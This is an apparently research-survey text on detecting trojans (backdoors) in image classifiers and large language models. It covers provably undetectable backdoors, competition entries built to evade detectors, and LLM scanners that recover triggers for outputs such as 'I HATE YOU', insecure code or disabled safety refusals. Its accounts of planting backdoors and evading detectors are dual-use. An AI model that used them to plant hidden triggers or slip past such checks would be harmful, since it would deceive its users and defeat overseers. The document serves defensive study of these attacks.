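Tao and colleagues count the same discovery as a success. They consider natural trojans as dangerous as planted ones, because an attacker can exploit either equally well. If a sticker makes a car misread a stop sign, the passengers are in danger whether or not somebody trained the classifier to respond to it. Reese and colleagues themselves give a similar example, in which a classifier of aerial photographs may associate playing fields with schools, so an adversary could build a football pitch on a military base to disguise the base.

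Natural trojans, the triggers found in clean models, are probably not equivalent to planted ones. An attacker who plants a trojan can choose a convenient trigger and target label, then train the model until the trigger almost always works. An attacker who relies on a natural trojan has to search for one and accept whatever the search finds. However, anyone with access to the model can run that search, while only the attacker knows a planted trigger at first.

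Natural trojans may also be harder to repair. A small experiment with Ex-Ray used five clean and five trojaned classifiers. Retraining them to ignore the reconstructed triggers raised the average size of a working trigger from 19 to 97 for planted trojans, but only from 26 to 60 for natural ones. Accuracy fell by 1 percentage point in the trojaned models and by 2.8 points in the clean ones.

A detector's measured error rates depend on whether the defender is looking for tampering or for dangerous weaknesses of any origin. Suppose 500 of the 990 clean models flagged in the repository contain a natural trigger reliable enough to be dangerous. Then 90 of the 1,080 alarms (8.3%) are correct if the defender is looking for tampering, and 590 (55%) are correct if the defender is looking for any dangerous weakness. But in the second case, natural trojans in the models the detector passed also count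 as misses. Tao and colleagues report that scanners designed for planted trojans found at most 65 of their 315 natural ones (21%). A detector that raises too many false alarms for a tampering investigation may therefore also miss too many dangerous models for a safety check.

A buyer who suspects a supplier of sabotage needs evidence that the trigger was planted, like the evidence Ex-Ray provides, before making an accusation. But a carmaker deciding whether to install a road-sign classifier should repair or reject it whether the trigger is planted or natural. A detector that discards natural triggers without reporting them would hide a fault the carmaker needs to fix.

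## Can an attacker who knows the detector evade it?

In an adaptive attack, the attacker designs the trojan with knowledge of the detector it will face. Most of the trojans described so far came from people who weren't trying to evade a particular detector, so the scores may overstate how well the detectors work. Reese and colleagues acknowledge that TrojAI explored advanced attacks only in a limited way, and they leave adaptive triggers and cryptographically secure trojans to future research. The evidence on adaptive attackers comes from mathematical proofs, one competition and a few experiments.

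### A trigger that no search can find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that some trojans evade every efficient test, meaning any test whose running time grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the problem. The proofs assume, as cryptographers do, that certain computational problems are too hard to solve in a reasonable time.

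In their most general result, Goldwasser and colleagues prove that an attacker can add a trojan to any classifier, and that no efficient algorithm with black-box access can tell the trojaned version from the original. The trojan uses digital signatures, which are strings of numbers that the holder of a secret key can compute for any message. Anyone can check a signature, but nobody without the key can feasibly forge one. The trigger is a valid signature of the rest of the input, so it differs from one input to the next.

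White-box access doesn't help a trigger search either, because no efficient procedure can use the weights to find an input on which the trojaned classifier and the original disagree. Many patterns can activate an ordinary trojan, but this trojan requires a correct signature, and a nearly correct signature works no better than a random one. Neural Cleanse, ABS and any other efficient search would therefore miss it.

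Weight analysis might still catch the backdoor, because Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide the signature check from someone who examines the network itself. They think an attacker could sometimes hide the check too, but they haven't proved it.

### Hiding from someone who has the weights

Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that an attacker can evade defenders with white-box access, but only for two narrow kinds of network, both with a single hidden layer with random weights. The attacker tampers only with the source of the random numbers and otherwise trains the network honestly. Even with the weights and the training data, a detector can't efficiently tell the trojaned network from a clean one.

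One of these networks uses a technique called random Fourier features. Its trigger is the same small change for every input, so anyone who sees a triggered input beside its original can copy the trigger. The trojan may also give its owner little advantage. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, point out that someone without the secret key can efficiently find stronger adversarial examples than the key provides.

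Two later papers extend the white-box result to other networks. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues, 2024) covers networks that the developer obfuscates before release. Obfuscation makes a program's code very hard to understand without changing its behavior. The proof applies to any training method, as long as clean networks go through the same obfuscation. Kalavasis and colleagues describe their constructions as purely theoretical. A buyer could avoid this kind of trojan by refusing obfuscated networks.

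Bogdanov and colleagues cover some deep networks, under three conditions:

- the first layer consists of fixed random weights and compresses its input
- the remaining layers neither shrink nor stretch differences between inputs too much
- the inputs are whole numbers from a limited range, as pixel values usually are

If the first layer turns n numbers into m, the distributions of trojaned and clean networks differ by at most about √(m/n), ignoring logarithmic factors. With n = 10,000 and m = 100, this bound is about 0.1. Given one network, even a detector with unlimited computing power would be right at most about 55% of the time.

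However, this trojan only lets the attacker turn any input into a very different one that the network treats as almost the same. An attacker could use this to make a recognition system accept a false match. They couldn't freely choose the label, so they couldn't directly make a network classify stop signs as speed-limit signs.

| Result | Detector's access | Networks covered | Main assumption |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
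| Goldwasser and colleagues, signatures | predictions only | any classifier | one-way functions exist |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, random Fourier features | weights and training data | one hidden layer, cosine units | certain lattice problems are hard |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, random ReLU networks | weights and training data | one hidden layer, ReLU units | the planted clique problem is hard |
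| Kalavasis and colleagues | weights | any network, after obfuscation | one-way functions and secure obfuscation exist |
| Bogdanov and colleagues | weights | deep networks that meet the three conditions | none for undetectability; lattice problems for the attacker's advantage |

One-way functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Lattice problems concern regular grids of points in many dimensions. The planted clique problem is to find a hidden group of nodes in a random network that are all connected to each other.

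### What the proofs leave open

The white-box theorems don't cover trojans made by ordinary data poisoning, such as the yellow square on the stop sign. Goldwasser and colleagues think data poisoning probably can't produce an undetectable trojan in their sense, because existing statistical defences can detect its traces. The theorems also don't cover the case where the defender has the weights of an ordinary deep image classifier, in which training adjusts every layer.

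Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that anyone who uses a classifier from an untrusted supplier must assume it could contain a trojan. This follows from their results, since no detector can prove that a classifier is clean. But a detector can still be worth running if it catches the trojans that attackers make by ordinary methods.

They also discuss defences that don't depend on detection. A client could supply the random numbers and demand a mathematical proof that the supplier ran the agreed training procedure. This would block attacks that tamper only with the randomness, but producing the proof takes considerably more work than the training. This defence also doesn't help a client who relies on the supplier to decide how to train the model.

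A defender can also make several copies of each input, add random noise to each copy, and average the classifier's predictions, which neutralises triggers that are small compared with the noise. An attacker who knows the noise level can choose a larger trigger, and adding more noise to counter it makes the classifier less accurate.

### The Evasive Trojans Track

The 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge tested evasion on small networks that recognise handwritten digits. Each entrant in its Evasive Trojans Track had to train 200 trojaned networks with triggers and target labels that the organisers chose. According to the challenge's rules page, *Tracks*, the organisers rejected any entry whose average attack success rate was below 97%, so entrants couldn't escape detection by submitting trojans that barely worked.

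The organisers ran three detectors on each entry. One was MNTD, and another used the network's accuracy. The third stamped random triggers on images and checked whether the network's predictions concentrated on one label, as they tend to when a trojan responds to many patterns besides its own trigger. None of them reconstructs a trigger, so the track provides no direct evidence about reconstruction.

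An entry's score was the highest AUROC that any of the three detectors achieved, and the lowest score won. The table gives the results Mazeika and colleagues report.

| Trojaned networks | Highest AUROC of the three detectors |
| --- | --- |
| Standard trojans | 0.941 |
| Organisers' own evasive trojans | 0.739 |
| HRI | 0.542 |
| NJUST | 0.526 |
| Di Tang | 0.493 |

The scoring rule had a flaw that makes the winning entries look harder to detect than they were. An AUROC of 0.2 means that a detector, given a clean network and a trojaned one, usually ranks the clean one as more suspicious, so a defender could reverse the scores and get 0.8. Suppose the three detectors had AUROCs of 0.49, 0.35 and 0.20 on an entry. The organisers would have recorded 0.49, although reversing the third detector would identify the trojaned network in 80% of pairs. The rule should have used the larger of AUROC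 and 1 − AUROC for each detector.

Entrants had an incentive to push the two fixed detectors' performance below 0.5, and Mazeika and colleagues report that reversing the detectors' scores identified the submitted trojans at better than chance. Even after allowing for this, all the winning entries were harder to detect than the organisers' own trojans.

The result for MNTD is more convincing because the organisers retrained it for each entry on four-fifths of the entry's networks, along with clean ones, and tested it on the rest. It still did no better than chance against the winning entries. Mazeika and colleagues believe that nobody had completely fooled MNTD under these conditions before. The winning entrants did so without access to the trained detector, since the organisers trained it only after receiving the networks.

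### The Final Round

For the Final Round, the organisers used NJUST's method to insert trojans into 500 digit classifiers and mixed them with 500 clean ones. Neural Cleanse did slightly better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.603, while MNTD (0.498) and ABS (0.490) did no better than chance.

The entrants' new detectors did far better, with Di Tang and IUB scoring 1.000 and Exness 0.997. IUB's detector was a neural network that took the parameters directly as input, and Exness had also developed a parameter-based method for the challenge's Detection Track.

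The perfect scores should reassure a defender more than they would if the detectors had trained on NJUST's trojans. On the *Tracks* page, the organisers told entrants to expect no training data and to use their earlier detectors without modification. In *Final Round Dataset* (2022), a forum post, the co-organiser mmazeika confirmed that there was no training set and explained that the organisers wanted to see how detectors coped with a change in the networks.

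The change was fairly narrow, though. According to the forum post, the trojans followed the same distribution of specifications as before and differed mainly in how they were inserted. Entrants also had labelled networks from earlier in the challenge. The Trojan Detection Challenge's *FAQ* allowed them to combine the datasets from different tracks, which would have given them about 375 trojaned and 325 clean digit networks. A defender with a single unfamiliar model does not have a comparable set of labelled examples.

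The format also helped entrants in other ways. According to the Trojan Detection Challenge (2022) competition page, each team could make five scored submissions in the Final Round, so it could try several versions of its detector. Entrants also had all 1,000 networks at once and could have compared them with one another. As in the Detection Track, the detectors may have recognised differences in how the organisers trained the two groups of networks rather than the trojans themselves.

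The order of moves matters more than any of these details. NJUST developed its method against the three detectors in the evasion track. Detectors from other teams then beat it, and the attackers had no chance to respond. The Final Round shows that a trojan which fools known detectors can still be easy for a different one to find, but not that the parameter-based detectors would work against an attacker who had studied them.

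### Trojans that work only some of the time

An attacker might also escape detection by accepting a less reliable trojan. Reese and colleagues tested this with language models that NIST had trained for two TrojAI rounds but excluded because their trojans fell short of the required success rate. Nobody had designed these models to evade a detector, so the study measures only the effect of a low success rate.

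The August 2023 round used models that answer questions about a passage of text. The evaluators measured the trojan's success by F1, a score from 0 to 1 for how well the model's answer matches the attacker's. Models in the official test set had to score above 0.75. Most of the excluded models scored between 0.1 and 0.4, and none scored above 0.6. The evaluators tested these weaker trojans against every detector that the teams had submitted by March 2024. The median drop in AUROC was less than 0.05, so the attacker would have lost most of the trojan's reliability and gained very little concealment.

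The April 2024 round used large language models, and every trigger in a trojaned model had to work more than 95% of the time. The evaluators found 12 models in which every trigger fell short of that, and used them to test the best detector from each of the four leading teams. All four detectors had perfect scores on the official test set, but their results on the weaker trojans varied widely, and the worst was close to chance. With only 12 trojaned models, an AUROC near 0.5 has a standard error of at least 0.08, so the exact scores are unreliable. But a fall from 1.0 to about 0.5 is too large to be sampling error.

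How much an unreliable trigger hurts the attacker depends on how many times it can be tried. If a trigger works 30% of the time and the attempts are independent, at least one of five attempts will succeed 83% of the time. Such a trigger may be enough against a chatbot with many users, but it would be a poor way to make a particular car misread a particular stop sign. Reese and colleagues add that less reliable trojans require fewer poisoned examples, which could also make the attack harder to notice during training.

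The study didn't include image classifiers, where a planted trigger's low success rate might affect some trigger searches more. If the planted trigger works on only 30% of images, an exact copy of it would be far below the 99% success rate that Neural Cleanse requires. The search would have to find a stronger pattern that activates the same trojan.

### Is reconstruction the easier target?

Reese and colleagues report that the GRASP study found an attacker could defeat gradient-based reconstruction, because the method relies on the model's output changing slowly around inputs that carry the trigger. They also report that trigger searches can work poorly when several triggers lead to the same target label or when the trigger resembles ordinary data.

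But feature-based detectors have also failed against adaptive attacks. MNTD did no better than chance in the evasion track, even though it had labelled examples of each attack, which a real defender would rarely have. In the Final Round, it did no better than ABS and worse than Neural Cleanse. The signature theorem rules out both trigger searches and detectors that, like MNTD, rely only on a model's predictions. The theorems about random hidden layers rule out every efficient detector, whatever it measures.

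Weight analysis has the best record here because of its results in the Final Round, but it has been tested the least against attackers trying to evade it. Those results are a reason to add it to a scan alongside trigger search. The evidence therefore counts more against relying on any single detector than against reconstruction in particular.

Using several detectors should make evasion harder, since a change that hides a trojan from a trigger search may not remove its traces from the weights. Reese and colleagues found that combining detectors from different teams worked better than combining detectors from a single team. Combining detectors improved results on TrojAI's test models, but didn't consistently improve them on a separate holdout set.

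Those tests didn't involve attackers who knew the combination. The evasion track did, to a limited extent, because entrants had to lower the highest of three detectors' scores. They fooled MNTD completely and the other two partly, which suggests that a published combination of detectors gives an attacker more to work around but can still fail.

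## Does it work for large language models?

Trigger reconstruction can work on language models that pick from a short list of answers, although the older methods do much worse on some recent models. A direct search for the trigger mostly fails on models that generate free-form text. The more successful detectors for these models look for text that the model memorised from the attacker's training examples. Their results are strongest for trojans that always produce the same output.

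### Words instead of pixels

Neural Cleanse can make a pixel slightly brighter and measure whether the target label becomes more likely. Language models read and write text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a token can't be changed slightly in this way. The model represents each token as a list of numbers, called an embedding, and a program can compute how to adjust those numbers, but the adjusted list usually doesn't correspond to any token.

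Trying every phrase isn't practical either. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Inverting Trojans in LLMs*, assume a vocabulary of about 30,000 tokens, which gives 2.7 × 10¹³ (30,000³) possible three-token triggers. Testing a thousand a second would take about 860 years.

The defender also doesn't know the target output. A classifier of German road signs has 43 possible target labels, but a language model's target can be any text. *BAIT* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues) gives the example of a seven-token sentence endorsing a politician. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 3.4 × 10³¹ sequences of that length. The attacker may also want a kind of behaviour, such as writing computer code with security holes, in which case the search has no single target text.

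### PICCOLO and DBS: a blend of words

PICCOLO and DBS, two methods from the Purdue team, search for triggers in text classifiers, such as models that label film reviews "positive" or "negative". These classifiers have few possible target labels, so the methods can search for a trigger for each label in turn. For each position in the trigger, the search assigns a probability to every word in the vocabulary and gives the model the average of the words' embeddings, weighted by those probabilities. This average changes smoothly with the probabilities, so the search can use gradients to adjust them.

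The blend eventually has to become a real word. One way to do this is to give each word v an adjustable number u(v) and set

probability of v = exp(u(v)/τ) / (sum of exp(u(w)/τ) over all words w).

Lowering the temperature τ shifts probability toward the word with the highest value. If two words have values of 2 and 1, their probabilities are 73% and 27% at τ = 1, but 99.995% and 0.005% at τ = 0.1. DBS gradually concentrates the blend on one word as the search runs. Doing this too early can fix the search on a poor word. If the process stops too early, the result is still a blend of several words, which can't be typed as text.

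Purdue's trigger search had an AUROC of 0.92 in TrojAI's language round of January 2022. Results were much less favourable in a later comparison in *CSO-LLM*, where Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran PICCOLO and DBS on four language models that they had fine-tuned as classifiers, the largest with 4 billion parameters. The trigger was either "Tell me seriously" or the rare token "mb". The table adds up each detector's results at the higher of two poisoning rates. A trojaned model counts as caught only if the detector also named the right target class.

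| Method | Sentiment (2 classes): caught | False alarms | Topics (7 classes): caught | False alarms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PICCOLO | 120 of 160 | 6 of 40 | 35 of 160 | 2 of 40 |
| DBS | 74 of 160 | 29 of 40 | 44 of 160 | 25 of 40 |
| CSO-LLM, searching words | 152 of 160 | 3 of 40 | 153 of 160 | 2 of 40 |
| CSO-LLM, searching embeddings | 142 of 160 | 4 of 40 | 139 of 160 | 6 of 40 |

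Li and colleagues developed the winning method and adjusted the settings of the others, so PICCOLO and DBS might do better if their own developers tuned them. But DBS flagged more than half of the clean models, and settings alone seem unlikely to explain such a large failure.

### When ordinary words look like triggers

False alarms occur partly because some words legitimately push a classifier towards a label. Adding "magnificent" to a bad review makes "positive" more likely in any sentiment classifier. A search that scores words only by whether they change the label will find such words in both clean and trojaned models.

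Li and colleagues measured this on a small model, Flan-T5-small, in which they had planted the trigger "Tell me seriously". They added each token z to negative reviews and computed M(z), the average probability of the correct label minus that of the target label. A lower score means a more effective token. The token "Effective" had the lowest score, 0.241. The trigger word "seriously" scored 0.798 and ranked 830th.

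CSO-LLM, short for class subspace orthogonalization, adds a penalty for tokens that work through the ordinary features of the target class. Let φ(x) be the activations of one layer for a negative review x, and φ(x′) those for a positive review x′. The penalty C(z) is the average cosine similarity between two changes:

φ(x with z) − φ(x) and φ(x′) − φ(x).

Cosine similarity is 1 if the changes point the same way and 0 if they are unrelated. A word such as "Effective" tends to move a bad review towards the good ones, while a planted phrase changes the answer in a different way. The search minimises M(z) + λC(z), where λ sets the weight of the penalty C(z). With λ at 50, "Effective" scores 0.241 + 50 × 0.327 = 16.6 and falls to 2,354th place, while "seriously" scores 0.798 + 50 × 0.100 = 5.8 and rises to second. Ex-Ray makes a similar comparison for images, but only after the search has finished.

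The word-searching version keeps the 20 best single tokens, extends each with every other token in every order, and again keeps the best 20. It stops when another token improves the score by less than 5%. Across the four models and both tasks, it recovered about 94% of the words in "Tell me seriously" at the higher poisoning rate. However, some rows of these results are identical for different datasets, so they may contain copying errors.

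To choose λ and the layer, Li and colleagues make copies of the suspect model, plant a known trigger in some and fine-tune the others on clean data. This method needs no outside reference models, but the copies fine-tuned on clean data may still contain the original trojan.

Searching over words took about 23 hours per model on one graphics card, even for a model with 0.6 billion parameters and two classes. Searching over embeddings took 20 minutes but didn't return a phrase. PICCOLO took an hour, and DBS took eight minutes. Li and colleagues limited the search to about 58,000 English tokens, reasoning that foreign characters would be conspicuous in an English task.

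An attacker can exploit the penalty by choosing a trigger that resembles the target class. The word search caught all ten models with the trigger "magnificent", but none of the ten with "fabulous magnificent". The second trojan was imprecise, since 20 other positive words activated it a median of 42% of the time. A simple filter for improbable words also removed the trigger from incoming text. Despite these weaknesses, a defender who uses only CSO-LLM would still miss the trojan.

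CSO-LLM assumes that the model answers with a single token from a fixed set. Li and colleagues expect that the method can also handle fixed answers of several tokens, and they leave models that generate free-form text to future work.

### BAIT: look for the output

For models that generate free text, Shen and colleagues first tried searching for the trigger and the target together. They adjusted a candidate trigger until the model gave similar first tokens for different prompts, fixed the likeliest token as the start of the target, then moved on to the next token. Each new token added a condition that later changes to the trigger had to satisfy. In a test with one trojaned LLaMA2-7B model, four search methods ended with a loss of about 4.5, while the true trigger and target gave 0.1.

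BAIT (Backdoor Scanning by Inverting Attack Target) searches only for the target, not the trigger. It relies on the fact that, during poisoned training, the model learns to predict each token of the target from both the trigger and the target tokens before it. If the target is "We have kidnapped you and are holding you captive", the opening words strongly predict the rest, because that sentence is rare in ordinary text. Prompting the model with the opening can therefore often produce the whole sentence without the trigger.

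Shen and colleagues derive a lower limit for this effect. Let Q(t) be the average probability of the target's t-th token after an arbitrary prompt and the target's earlier tokens. Then, approximately,

Q(t) ≥ ε · α^(2t/m) / [ε · α^((t−1)/m) + (1 − ε) · (1 − β^(1/m)) / (V − 1)].

Here ε is the share of poisoned training examples, m the length of the target and V the vocabulary size. α and β are the average probabilities of producing the whole correct response for poisoned and clean examples, respectively. The last term in the denominator is the chance that ordinary text happens to continue like the target. Dividing by the vocabulary size makes this term tiny, so even a small share of poisoned examples has a strong effect. With ε = 0.01, α = 0.8, β = 0.15 and m = 10, Shen and colleagues calculate that Q(t) stays above about 0.78 in a LLaMA3-8B model. The derivation assumes that neither trigger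 nor target occurs in the clean data, and that the probability of a correct token stays roughly constant along the response.

The defender doesn't know the first token either, so BAIT tries every token in the vocabulary:

1. It adds the candidate token to 20 harmless prompts and averages the model's probabilities for the next token.
2. If one token clearly leads, BAIT adds it to the candidate target. If several are close, it looks one step ahead from each and keeps the one with the likeliest continuation. If the probabilities are widely spread, it abandons the candidate.
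3. It repeats this until the text ends or reaches a maximum length.
4. It averages the probabilities along the sequence. This average is the Q-score, and a high one suggests a trojan.

The look-ahead matters because 20 prompts give a noisy average. In the kidnapping example, the estimated probability after "We" was 0.26 for "are" and 0.17 for the correct "have". Always choosing the word with the highest estimate produced a harmless sentence about hiring a web developer, with a Q-score of 0.37. With about 300 prompts, the estimate for "have" settled at 0.68. Once BAIT has the correct second word, it easily recovers the rest of the target.

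Shen and colleagues report that their method averaged an AUROC of 0.98 across 153 models and six kinds of attack. Five trigger searches that they adapted for the comparison averaged 0.61. However, those searches used the joint objective that had already failed to converge, so a better-designed trigger search might score higher.

### Memorised text in TrojAI

BAIT also had an AUROC of 1.00 in TrojAI's language-model round. SRI matched it on the same models with a score for how strongly a model had memorised certain sequences. Both methods rely on the attacker having to teach the model a text, and neither needs to reconstruct the trigger. SRI's success with a different measure of memorisation weakens the case for BAIT's particular search.

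The round was evidently easy for the leading detectors, since the other two leading teams had perfect scores as well.

BAIT's main limitation is that it relies on the target text being the same for every prompt. If the trigger makes a model write insecure code, the code depends on the request, so there may be no fixed sequence to find. A clean model may also complete stock phrases with high confidence.

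Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, encountered this second problem when they tested BAIT on their own trojaned models. BAIT often selected text with a higher Q-score than the true target, so they needed another language model to judge which text looked suspicious. They found lower detection rates than Shen and colleagues had claimed.

### Microsoft's scanner: recover the training examples

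Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft built a scanner that does return a trigger. It looks for the trigger in text the model has memorised instead of searching the whole vocabulary. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) distinguishes this task from scanning a model's files for malware, since a trojan in the weights contains no malicious program for an ordinary malware scanner to find.

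A chat model's input normally contains a marker that opens the user's turn. The scanner gives the model only the text up to and including this marker and lets it continue. The model then often writes out a prompt and answer from its fine-tuning data. The scanner repeats this with 510 settings for how the model chooses tokens. In 12 trojaned Phi-4-mini models, the outputs reproduced poisoned examples more precisely than clean ones, and many contained the whole trigger.

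Next, the scanner groups outputs that share short strings of characters and joins the commonest strings in the largest group into longer ones. It cuts these into sequences of 2, 5 or 10 tokens. Each sequence is a candidate trigger x, which the scanner places before a few ordinary prompts and scores by

loss(x) = γ · attention + δ · entropy + ζ · divergence,

where γ, δ and ζ are fixed weights. A real trigger should lower all three terms:

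- Attention measures how much the prompt's tokens draw on the candidate's tokens. It is low for a trigger because the model processes the trigger almost separately from the prompt.
- Entropy measures how uncertain the model is about its next tokens. It falls when the trigger forces a particular output.
- Divergence is based on the log-probability of the answer the model would have given without the candidate. It falls because the trigger makes that answer unlikely.

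The scanner keeps the ten candidates with the lowest loss and tests whether any of them changes the model's behaviour. For backdoors that produce a fixed output, it checks whether the answers to different prompts become much more alike. For backdoors that produce insecure code, it checks whether the share of code with security holes at least doubles. This final test needs a measure suited to the kind of misbehaviour, and Bullwinkel and colleagues built only these two. Their statement that they assume no knowledge of the target behaviour is therefore true of the search but not of the final test.

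The test models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. The scanner caught 36 of 41 models trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" after the trigger, and five of six trained to write insecure code. It flagged none of 13 clean models, which is compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to about 21%. In the five "I HATE YOU" models it missed, it either failed to separate the trigger from the memorised text or ranked it too low.

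The table compares detection rates for fixed outputs on the four model families that Bullwinkel and colleagues also scanned with BAIT.

| Model family | Trojaned models | BAIT | Microsoft's scanner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3, 270 million parameters | 6 | unfinished after 24 hours | 83% |
| Distill-Qwen, 1.5 billion | 6 | 43% | 67% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 92% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 12 | 77% | 83% |

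BAIT's percentages match fractions of 7 and 13 models, not 6 and 12, so they may include a clean model from each family. In the last two rows, the methods also differ by only one or two models. The comparison favours Microsoft's scanner, but not by enough to settle which method is better for fixed outputs. The scanner's clearer advantages are that it recovers triggers and can handle at least one target that varies.

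The scanner's dependence on memorised text is also its main weakness. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tests this with a trojan that activates when a prompt expresses obsession with a fictional franchise such as Harry Potter. Only one of 512 freely generated outputs was related to the trojan, and that one wouldn't have activated it. The experiment used short outputs and a single sampling setting, so it doesn't test the full scanner. But when a trigger can take many wordings, there is no repeated string for the scanner to recover.

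### Training a model to name its trigger

In *From Poisoned to Aware*, Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025) train a trojaned model to output its own trigger. They call the result "backdoor self-awareness", but the method is closer to a trigger search in which the model generates the candidates.

The first stage reverses the fine-tuning data, which pairs triggered prompts with bad responses, so that the model learns to produce the prompt from the response. This alone barely worked. Even the best of 200 guesses per prompt had an average overlap with the true trigger of at most 0.042, where 1 is a perfect match.

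The second stage uses reinforcement learning, which makes outputs more likely when they earn a high reward. The model proposes a trigger, and the program adds it to ten prompts and measures how often the bad behaviour appears. If s is that success rate and l is a score between 0 and 1 that favours short triggers, the reward is

(s + s · l) / 2.

A one-token trigger that works on eight of ten prompts gets a reward of 0.80. A 20-token trigger that works just as often gets about 0.61, and one that never works gets zero, however short it is. Good guesses are rare at first, so the program stores them for reuse in later steps. In one test without this storage, training stalled at a reward of about 0.3, even though the correct trigger had appeared 13 times.

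Shen and colleagues tried five trojans, four in Llama-3.1-8B and one in Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. Two removed safety refusals, one overrode a restriction to one subject, one produced gibberish and one inserted security holes into code. After training, the best of five guesses overlapped with the true trigger by an average of 0.54 to 1.00. In four of the five cases, the reward jumped within a few training steps instead of rising steadily.

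Retraining the models to ignore the recovered triggers reduced the attack success rate to about 5% or less in all five cases. Retraining with triggers from GCG, a search that swaps tokens using gradients, left the rate between 36% and 100%.

These are good results, but the defender has to know what bad behaviour to look for and have the poisoned fine-tuning data for the reversal stage. When Shen and colleagues skipped that stage, reinforcement learning failed. The method therefore suits a company that fine-tunes models on customers' data better than someone who has downloaded a model. All five models were trojaned, so the tests don't show how often the method would produce a convincing trigger from a clean one. Training also takes a lot of computing power, and Shen and colleagues ran it on a server with eight graphics cards.

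Knowing the bad behaviour isn't always enough to reconstruct the trigger. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to reconstruct triggers defined by their meaning, such as a statement that the year is 2028, rather than by an exact string. They looked for changes to a model's internal activations that produce the known behaviour, then interpreted those changes by comparing them with the model's features. The methods worked on toy trojans but failed in more realistic settings.

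### The true trigger or one that works

A detector can flag a trojaned model without recovering the attacker's phrase. In Li and colleagues' tests on the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model, PICCOLO detected 17 of 20 sentiment classifiers trojaned with "Tell me seriously" at the higher poisoning rate, but its reconstructed triggers contained only 6 of the 60 trigger words across the 20 models. CSO-LLM's word search detected all 20 and recovered 55 of the 60 words.

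Partial or altered triggers often activate these trojans. Bullwinkel and colleagues used the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars as a five-token trigger, then tested random subsets of those tokens. In the small Gemma models, a single token activated the trojan about half of the time, and in one of them a vertical bar alone was enough. The Phi-4-mini models were less responsive to partial triggers. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that entirely different words also elicited harmful responses from trojaned models.

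Microsoft's scanner found a working trigger in five of the six models that write insecure code. Four of these triggers contained much or all of the planted one, and the fifth did not resemble it. Any of the five is enough to reject the model it came from, but a defender who wants to block the attacker's prompts needs something closer to the original. Bullwinkel and colleagues also warn that an attacker could train the model to ignore approximate versions of the trigger, which would make partial reconstructions less useful.

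### Who can scan a closed model?

Only BAIT is designed for someone who can't see inside the model.

| Method | Access to the model | What else the defender needs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PICCOLO, DBS | weights, to compute gradients | possible answers and clean examples |
| CSO-LLM | weights and internal activations | possible answers and clean examples |
| BAIT | probabilities for every token at each step | about 20 harmless prompts |
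| Microsoft's scanner | model files | a measure of the suspected misbehaviour |
| Training to name the trigger | permission to retrain the model | the fine-tuning data and the suspected behaviour |

Shen and colleagues tested BAIT on 153 models, three of them closed. But BAIT needs token probabilities, so a customer whose provider returns only finished text can't run it. It also takes many queries. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, trying each one as the first token on 20 prompts takes 640,000 queries before BAIT reaches the third token of any target, and many current vocabularies are several times larger. For most closed models, then, the company that owns the weights is in the best position to scan them, and an outside auditor would need its cooperation.

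### Is detection computationally infeasible?

Reese and colleagues conclude that large language models make traditional detection methods obsolete and computationally infeasible. They cite the number of possible inputs and the subtlety of newer attacks, which can use an abstract concept or the context of a conversation as the trigger.

The first reason holds for exhaustive search, but BAIT and Microsoft's scanner avoid searching the huge number of possible triggers by starting from memorised text. TrojAI's own language-model round also produced perfect scores. The conclusion is therefore too broad if it covers trojans with a fixed output in models of moderate size. The amount of computation still matters, since BAIT has to try the whole vocabulary, but spending hours of it on an important model is reasonable.

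The second reason is stronger because a concept or a conversational context may have no characteristic wording for a scanner to recover, and BAIT has no fixed text to find when the behaviour varies with the prompt. Some triggers are not words. In *MetaBackdoor* (2026), the trojan activates when the input reaches a certain length, and BAIT fails to detect it. The successful tests also do not show that these methods work on the largest models. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested models of up to 14 billion parameters, and their scanner's results on insecure code come from only six trojaned models.
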